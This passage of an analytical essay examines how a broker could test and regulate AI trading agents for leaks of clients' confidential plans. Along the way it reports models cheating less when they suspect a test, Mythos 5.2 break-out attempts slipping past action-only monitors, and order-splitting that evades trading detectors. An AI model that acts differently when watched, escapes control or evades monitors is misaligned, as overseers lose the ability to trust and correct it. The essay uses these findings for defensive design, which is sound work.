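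A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters because it sometimes changes the model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's barely moved, from 57 to 53. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, but in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says little about which way the choices changed or by how much.

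Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions.

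Both versions of a flip test give the model equal reason to suspect it is being tested, so a difference between them is still good evidence of a leak. But a false pass can occur if an adviser that would hint at a client's plan in ordinary work leaves the hint out of both versions. A pass is therefore worth much less when the barrier relies on the adviser's restraint than when the trading session has no login for clients' files and no messages from the adviser. Without that access, the session can't get the plan, whatever either model suspects.

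The broker can measure how much suspicion of a test affects the results by running each version with and without a line saying that it is a test. Detecting a 5-point difference in the secret's effect between these two conditions would take about 12,600 runs in total, four times as many as the basic test. To make the test more realistic, the broker could also use OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which starts from real conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the opening fixed and lets a new model continue. The broker could apply this to its clients' old conversations, changing only the plan.

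### Comparing the agent with an unconnected copy

Tests before release can't cover everything, so the broker also needs to monitor the agent in use. Client events are a natural place to look. For example, after a client tells the adviser about a large planned sale, the broker can check whether its trading session sells that share unusually often before the client places the order.

Public news can prompt the client and the trading agent to act at the same time, so the broker needs a control. Economists studying banks had to use other firms as controls, but the broker can run a second copy of the trading agent. This copy receives the same public data and starts each day with the same holdings, but it has no connection to clients' sessions and only simulates its trades. If both copies sell after a profit warning, the warning is enough to explain the sale, but if only the connected copy sells,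 the broker has reason to investigate. The control can't run on weights that may contain clients' secrets, because it could then act on those secrets too.

This kind of monitoring is slow. If the control sells after 5 per cent of client events, detecting a rise to 6 per cent takes about 8,200 events, and the broker can't produce client events on demand as it can test runs.

Comparing averages has one advantage over a monitor that judges each action separately, because it doesn't require recognising any particular trade as suspicious. Such monitors are becoming less reliable. In AISI's least protected simulated environment, 凤凰网科技 reports, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's break-out attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with below 15 per cent for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64 per cent of runs. Taylor,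 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### Judging firms by their trading results

Tuch proposed in 2014 that regulators judge banks in a similar way, by their trading statistics instead of their procedures. The regulator would calculate a firm's return on shares it traded while it held a client's confidential information about them, adjust for market movements, and compare the result with three others.

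| Benchmark | Innocent explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The firm's return on the rest of its portfolio | Its traders are generally skilful |
| Comparable firms' return on the same shares | Those shares did well for everyone |
| The firm's return on the same shares when it held no secret | It understands those companies unusually well |

If the firm beat the market only while it held secrets, and the gap was too large for luck, a leak would be the only plausible explanation left. Tuch would make firms publish these figures so that clients could take their business elsewhere, and would let regulators fine any firm that couldn't rebut the inference. Fines are necessary because leaks also harm other investors, by making markets less liquid and more volatile, and a firm's clients have no reason to punish it for that harm.

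Tuch concedes that the statistics can't show whether the barrier failed in a particular deal, that they work only where a firm is known to hold secrets, and that firms might game them or hire experts to dispute them. With an AI trader, a flip test could address the first problem. If the broker has kept the trading session's full context and the same version of the model, an investigator can rerun a suspicious purchase with and without the secret. If JP Morgan's trader had been a model that bought Rural Cellular equally often in both cases, that result would have been a much better defense for the bank than pointing to its barrier.

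Trading profits don't show whether a client was harmed. In the earlier example, front-running cost the client $20,000 on a sale of nearly $8 million, or about 0.25 per cent. If share prices typically move by 2 per cent a day for unrelated reasons, the broker would need about 1,000 orders with suspected front-running and 1,000 without to detect a loss of that size reliably. Finding no harm in a sample of 50 orders is therefore very weak evidence that clients weren't harmed.

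### False alarms, and who sees the data

Suppose a regulator tests 400 brokers and 20 of them have leaking barriers. With the 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power used above, it will catch 16 of the 20 but also flag 19 of the 380 whose barriers hold, so more than half of the alarms would be false. Checking more measures makes false alarms more likely. A broker that checks 20 unrelated measures of a sound barrier has a 64 per cent chance of at least one.

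A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires more data. Allowing one false alarm in 1,000 instead of one in 20 would raise the flip test from 1,570 runs of each version to about 3,400. That is practical for software, but waiting for twice as many client events may not be. It therefore makes sense to use live monitoring to pick out suspicious cases and flip tests to check them before anyone faces a fine.

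Live monitoring involves comparing clients' plans with the broker's trades, so whoever does it is above the wall and needs the same restrictions as a risk manager. Outsiders would be more credible, but they rarely get the data. OpenAI notes that AI companies usually can't share real conversations with independent researchers for privacy reasons. Tuch's scheme partly avoids this problem by publishing only summary figures, but someone still has to check how the firm calculated them.

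Flip tests do not require real clients, so an outside auditor could invent the clients and their secrets, hide them from the broker's engineers until the day of the test, and receive only the trading session's actions. This would prevent the broker from choosing secrets that it already knew its barrier could contain.

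## What barriers cost, and the alternatives

A barrier can pass every flip test and still leave clients worse off, because an agent sometimes needs the withheld facts to serve them. That harm has to be weighed against what other remedies can do. A broker can disclose its conflicts, accept a duty of loyalty, check orders before they reach the market, or leave part of the work to another firm.

### Two clients with the same order form

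The broker's order form leaves out a client's reasons for selling. Suppose two clients each ask to sell 200,000 shares by Friday, and the order session may extend a deadline if that serves the client. The first client is buying a house on Friday and will lose a $500,000 deposit if the money doesn't arrive. The second chose Friday only because the form required a date. On Thursday a rumour pushes the price down, and the session forecasts a recovery within a week. Selling now would bring in $200,000 less than waiting. The table shows how much each client loses compared with the best choice.

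| Client | Session sells by Friday | Session waits a week |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a house | Nothing | $300,000 (the deposit, less the better price) |
| In no hurry | $200,000 | Nothing |

The session has identical forms for both clients, so it can't do the right thing for both except by luck. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) proves the general point. Suppose an agent receives the same information in two situations that have no best action in common. A fixed rule picks the same action in both, so it is wrong in at least one. A rule that chooses at random has the same odds in both, so it can't be certain of picking the best action in both either. A more capable model faces the same limit, because it still lacks the information to tell the two situations apart.

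The average cost depends on how common each situation is. If a fraction *p* of these clients are buying a house, the lowest average cost the session can achieve without asking is the smaller of *p* × $300,000 and (1 − *p*) × $200,000. If half of them are buying a house, that is $100,000 an order, five times what front-running cost the client in the original example. If only 2 per cent are, it is $6,000. Withholding a fact therefore costs little when nearly every client wants the same thing.

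Kurz and colleagues mention two options for the agent, asking a question or holding the decision. But in a market, holding an order is the same as waiting, and the house buyer loses the deposit if nobody answers by Friday. A better option would be to add a box to the form that says whether the order can wait if the price falls. This reveals one more bit of information, and the session that receives it doesn't trade for the broker.

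Clients lose much less when a barrier keeps information from the broker's trading session than when it keeps information from the sessions that serve them. The trading session works for the broker, so the broker bears most of the loss when that session buys a share a client is about to sell. A broker should therefore strictly limit what its trading session learns and share more with the sessions that serve clients.

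Kurz and colleagues also simulated the problem with four invented wealth-management clients and eight decisions. Their software correctly optimised whatever instructions it received. When those instructions omitted clients' upcoming payments, two of its choices broke the limits meant to keep enough cash available. The simulation is too small and artificial to show how often this happens, but it shows that an agent can fail a client without making a mistake of its own.

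The EU's suitability rules limit how much client information an investment firm can hide from its AI adviser, because a firm that lacks the necessary information may not recommend an investment. A flight-booking service could hide customers' wealth from its agent to stop it from steering rich customers towards more expensive tickets, but an investment firm usually can't hide a client's wealth, because it has to know whether the client can afford to lose the money.

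### Facts the client might be owed

A client may also have a claim to information the firm holds. In *Kelly v Cooper*, a Bermuda case reported in 1993, an estate agent was selling two neighbouring houses for different owners. A buyer agreed to take one and then made an offer for the other. The agent said nothing about the first sale, and the second owner accepted the offer. He later argued that he could have got a higher price if he had known that the buyer wanted both houses. The Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, sided with the agent. Estate agents routinely act for competing sellers, so the contract contained an implied term that let this one do so and keep each seller's information confidential.

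The same thing can happen at the broker. One client confides a plan to sell 200,000 shares, which would lower the price by 40 cents. Another client, who owns 10,000 of the shares, asks the assistant whether to keep them, isn't told about the plan, and loses $4,000. The broker owed the first client confidentiality and could not have passed on the plan even without the barrier, so the barrier didn't really cause this loss. Tuch notes that barriers help firms reconcile such conflicting duties to different clients.

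Hiding the broker's own plans is harder to justify. If the broker wants to sell 300,000 shares, keeping that secret doesn't protect another client's confidence, and a client deciding whether to sell would like to know. A barrier that hides the broker's holdings from the adviser prevents the adviser from favouring the broker, but also from warning the client.

A court might not read the term from *Kelly v Cooper* into a contract for an AI assistant, because the judges relied on how estate agents ordinarily work. A company that advertises a personal agent invites its users to expect something closer to undivided loyalty, so it would be unwise to leave the term out of the written contract.

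### Disclosure

Separate software can tell the client that the broker owns the share, or that a fund pays the broker 1 percent. The client can then give the advice less weight, and the adviser doesn't need to know about the conflict. Disclosure also helps against built-in favouritism, which a barrier can't prevent. It doesn't stop front-running, because a broker that intends to trade on a client's plan won't disclose it.

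The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, already has guidelines that require endorsers to disclose connections that might affect how much weight people give their endorsements. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should in theory apply to AI agents, but it is unclear whether the FTC will enforce them when an agent acts without involving the consumer.

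Their main objection is that disclosure works only if consumers see it, have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and have an alternative if they dislike what they learn. A person who delegates a purchase may never see the options the agent rejected or its reasons for rejecting them. The agent may also complete a step where the shopper would have seen the disclosure, such as accepting a website's terms.

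This is a good argument against relying on disclosure, but it is weaker against some kinds of disclosure than others. Users learn almost nothing from a notice that the deployer may receive commissions. A list that includes the cheaper offer is much more useful. In tests by Maier and colleagues, asking for such a list followed by the cheapest acceptable choice almost eliminated sponsored flight recommendations. However, a list saves the user less work than an agent that makes the purchase.

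A firm can also disclose its interest to a reviewer instead of the client. Kurz and colleagues suggest writing it into the agent's objective, which becomes

*w* × (value to the client) + (1 − *w*) × (value to the firm)

The agent maximises this within limits set by law and by the client's mandate. With *w* at 0.95, it may make the client one unit worse off only if the firm gains at least 19 units. In six of the simulation's eight decisions, the declared weights led the software to choose a more expensive service than the one best for the client. This cost the clients between €1,178 and €2,264 and gained the firm between €3,062 and €10,381.

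A reviewer could at least object to those figures. But the weight can be misleading because its effect depends on the units. Suppose a firm measures the client's value in thousands of euros and its own in tens. With the same weight of 0.95, one euro for the firm then counts as much as about five euros for the client. The written objective also describes the agent's real behaviour only if training hasn't given the model an undeclared preference.

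### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to regulate conduct as well as notices. Under their proposal, companies that develop or deploy consumer agents would owe users a duty of loyalty, with at least four obligations:

- disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and similar relationships that could influence the agent
- don't steer users to the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests
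- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions

The duty would fall on companies because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. The brief says courts probably wouldn't impose the duty on their own, since agency law requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, so it calls on Congress to legislate. It suggests starting with sectors such as finance and health care, where professionals already have similar duties.

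In principle, this covers all three conflicts. The third obligation covers misuse of a client's plan, and under the agency law it draws on, misusing a client's information is a breach even if the client loses nothing. The second covers biased advice, whether the bias came from a fact in the context, an instruction or a training reward. A barrier addresses only bias that comes from a fact in the context.

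The proposal is deliberately limited to cases where an agent acts with delegated authority, and only within the scope of that authority. A company might therefore escape the duty by splitting the roles. If its agent recommends a fund and leaves the client to buy it, the company could argue that the client had delegated nothing, even though the bias entered through the recommendation. A statute would have to make clear that advice leading up to a delegated action counts as part of that action.

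The AI AGENT Act comes closest to a bill of this kind. Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft in June 2026 and, according to the U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), prohibits an agent from managing a user's affairs in a way that will "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". The agent may use a person's data only as needed for the service, and never for advertising, profiling or sale. It may not hand its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission, and the second agent then has the same duties. No contract or form of consent can waive these rules, which would weaken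 the defence in *Kelly v Cooper* because it rested on a contractual term. The draft leaves open whether an agent fails one user by keeping quiet about another user's plans.

The draft bill would not cover most brokers' own assistants, because its duties apply to agents that people authorise to deal with online platforms that have more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the bill is based on the assumption that people will get their agents from independent providers. The bill does let the FTC write special terms for agents that a platform supplies itself, such as Alexa for Shopping, where the conflict is sharpest.

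The draft also requires the company that provides an agent to take reasonable measures to keep it within the duties, and a pattern of violations counts against the provider. The ban on self-dealing has a gap in its wording, because it covers what benefits the "custodial user agent", which the draft defines as software, whereas a commission benefits the provider. Separate bans on foreseeable harm and on acting against the user's reasonable expectations would probably cover most steering, but the text would be safer if it also named the provider's benefit.

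Enforcement is the bigger difficulty. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that users can't see most breaches and that each one usually costs little, so private lawsuits won't do much. The draft helps with small losses by having the FTC count every affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine. It does less to make breaches visible. Agents must keep records and show them to users on request, but they only have to record "actions taken", and an agent that ignores a $425 offer and buys at $450 has taken only one action. Requiring agents to record the options they rejected would fix this, but would take more storage.

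The draft also lets independent bodies certify agents, and the FTC would presume that a certified agent complies unless evidence shows otherwise. This could help users if certifiers ran flip tests, which could detect favouritism that no user would notice. If certifiers only read policy documents, the presumption would mostly protect providers.

Other critics object to what the bill leaves out. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it doesn't say when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays when an agent acts without authority. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* argued that the privacy and security protections such a system needs were not yet in place. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that the bill calls for the government's standards institute to develop ways to verify what a user has authorised, but doesn't require providers to adopt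 them.

### Checks on orders

A broker can also control what its agents do, rather than what they know or what motivates them. Rules on market access already require American brokers to check orders against price, size and capital limits before sending them to an exchange. Software can enforce a restricted list in the same way.

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such checks. They ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a simulated stock market for 1,680 sessions, with a legitimate job of either buying a fixed quantity cheaply or acting as a market maker. Gates could reject an order before it reached the market, and detectors looked for forbidden patterns afterwards.

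Neither model set off a detector while buying. As market makers, both sometimes traded with themselves, when a new order matched one of their own that was still waiting. Without gates, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions with only its task instructions, and in 2 of 30 with a one-sentence reminder about conduct added. Haiku did it in 3 of 240. The gates eliminated self-trading but cut Sonnet's completed two-way trading by about 15 per cent. Most of that reduction came from a rule limiting how many prices it could quote at once, which had little to do with self-trading.

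The absence of alerts proved very little, because a gate that rejects every self-matching order leaves none for a detector to find, whatever else the agent is doing. Nandi and colleagues also used a search program to look for ways around the detectors, and found that splitting a large order into small ones could evade all the rules they had written. A detector trained on data caught all 2,400 evasive sessions they tried, but it also flagged 15 per cent of the sessions of a large, legitimate market maker.

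None of their rules concerned a client's secret. Front-running is hard for any gate to stop, because an order to sell 50,000 shares looks the same whether it follows from a client's plan or from the morning's news. The gate can tell the two apart only if it has access to the plan, which puts it above the wall. It could then block the broker's sales of a share until the client has finished selling. But a rejection would itself hint at the client's plan, unless the gate works from a list that rarely changes and covers every share in which clients have large holdings. The gate also has to cover swaps, because a trader that can't sell the share can still use them to bet against it, as Morgan Stanley's favoured hedge fund did.

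*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a stricter gate. An AI model translates the firm's written rules into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The gate releases an order only if Lean accepts a proof that the order obeys the rules. If a rule caps each trade at 10 per cent of the day's available capital, for example, Lean would check the arithmetic. The check should be fast enough for trading, since Amazon's cloud business, which uses Lean for access permissions, averages about five microseconds per check.

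The proof guarantees only that an order obeys the rule as translated. If the translation is wrong, or an attacker has tampered with it, the gate will enforce the wrong rule. A proof also offers little advantage over an ordinary line of code when the rule is a single limit or a restricted list. It should be more useful when many rules interact and it is hard to see whether an order satisfies them all.

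Order checks can cap the damage from a leak, but they can't prove that there was none. That requires a flip test, which shows whether the order would have been the same without the client's plan.

### Leaving the work to different firms

The most drastic remedy is to separate the businesses. After the crash of 1929, congressional hearings revealed that National City Bank had packaged bad loans as securities and sold them to unsuspecting investors. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 then gave banks a year to choose between taking deposits and dealing in securities. A bank that learned a borrower was in trouble could no longer sell the borrower's new securities to the public and have its own loan repaid from the proceeds.

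*Eliminating Conflicts of Interests in Banks* (Avci, Schipani and Seyhun, 2018) describes how the separation weakened. Holding companies could own both kinds of business until later laws restricted them. The act barred banks' affiliates only from engaging "principally" in securities, and the Federal Reserve interpreted this more and more loosely, letting investment banking provide up to 5 per cent of a bank's gross revenue in 1986 and 25 per cent in 1996. In 1998 Citicorp agreed to merge with the insurer Travelers in open breach of the act, and the next year Congress repealed the ban on affiliation.

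Separation kept American banks from offering some services that foreign banks could offer in the United States, and supporters of repeal wanted the benefits of combining those services. Avci and colleagues present evidence that repeal also had drawbacks. Banks that advise a company can count as insiders and then have to report their own trades in its shares. These trades beat the market by more than 25 per cent on average, and by more than 40 per cent from 2002. The increase fits the view that separation had restrained banks, but much else changed in finance over the same years, so the timing alone can't prove it.

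Glass-Steagall still let an investment bank advise companies and trade for itself, so it didn't separate the roles that matter most to the broker's client. The Volcker Rule, which Congress passed in 2010, comes closer because it bans proprietary trading by banks and their affiliates. The German data suggest that proprietary trading is the right target, as the banks' advantage in borrowers' shares came from trades they had labelled proprietary. Tuch expected the rule to help by removing a strong incentive to get around information barriers, but he also expected vague definitions and broad exemptions to take away much of the benefit. The exemptions include market making, underwriting and hedging, and a market maker owns shares and gains from changes in their price much as a proprietary trader does. The rule doesn't apply to brokers like Virtu that have no bank in their group.

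For AI agents, separation would mean taking advice from one company's agent and using another company's agent to act on it. The AI AGENT Act would make this easier by requiring large platforms to admit a user's chosen agent on the same terms as the user. A shopper could then send an independent agent to Amazon. If the shopper pays a flat fee for the agent, its maker has no commission to gain from the sale. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees for this reason.

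An independent adviser solves only half of the client's problem, because the executing firm still receives the order to sell 200,000 shares and can sell first if it trades for its own account. The client also needs an executor that doesn't trade for itself, which may be harder to find than an independent adviser. Before 1986 the London Stock Exchange guaranteed such an executor by making its members choose between executing clients' orders and trading for their own account.

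Separate firms can also share information. Currency dealers' outside clients responded to the dealers' large trades, and outside hedge funds profited from Morgan Stanley's leaks. The executing firm could pay the adviser for referrals, which would restore the commission in another form, or buy its data on what clients are planning. If both firms rent their model from the same developer, their clients' conversations may be stored on the same company's servers. A contract can prohibit all of this, but a breach would be harder to investigate than one inside a single bank because each firm has records of only its own side of any exchange.

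Splitting the work between two firms also makes the house buyer's problem worse. Two agents inside one firm can add a box to the order form when they find they need it, but separate firms have to agree on a new standard first. Until they do, the client has to explain everything twice.

### Which remedies work together

Disclosure and restricted lists can undermine a barrier, so they can be combined with one only under the conditions in the table. A duty of loyalty works much better with a barrier, because the duty covers instructions and rewards, while the barrier produces logs that help show whether the firm kept its promises about clients' confidential information.

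| Remedy | Misuse of the client's plan | Bent advice | Built-in favouritism | Combines well with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information barrier | Yes | Yes | No | A duty of loyalty |
| Disclosure | No | Partly | Partly | A barrier, if separate software adds the disclosure |
| Duty of loyalty | Yes, if someone can prove a breach | Yes, if someone can prove a breach | Yes, if someone can prove a breach | Flip tests and records of rejected options |
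| Order gates and restricted lists | Partly | No | No | A barrier, if the gate is above the wall and the list rarely changes |
| Independent adviser on a flat fee | No | Mostly | Mostly | An executor that doesn't trade for itself |
| Executor that doesn't trade for itself | Mostly | No | No | An independent adviser, and a ban on selling clients' data |
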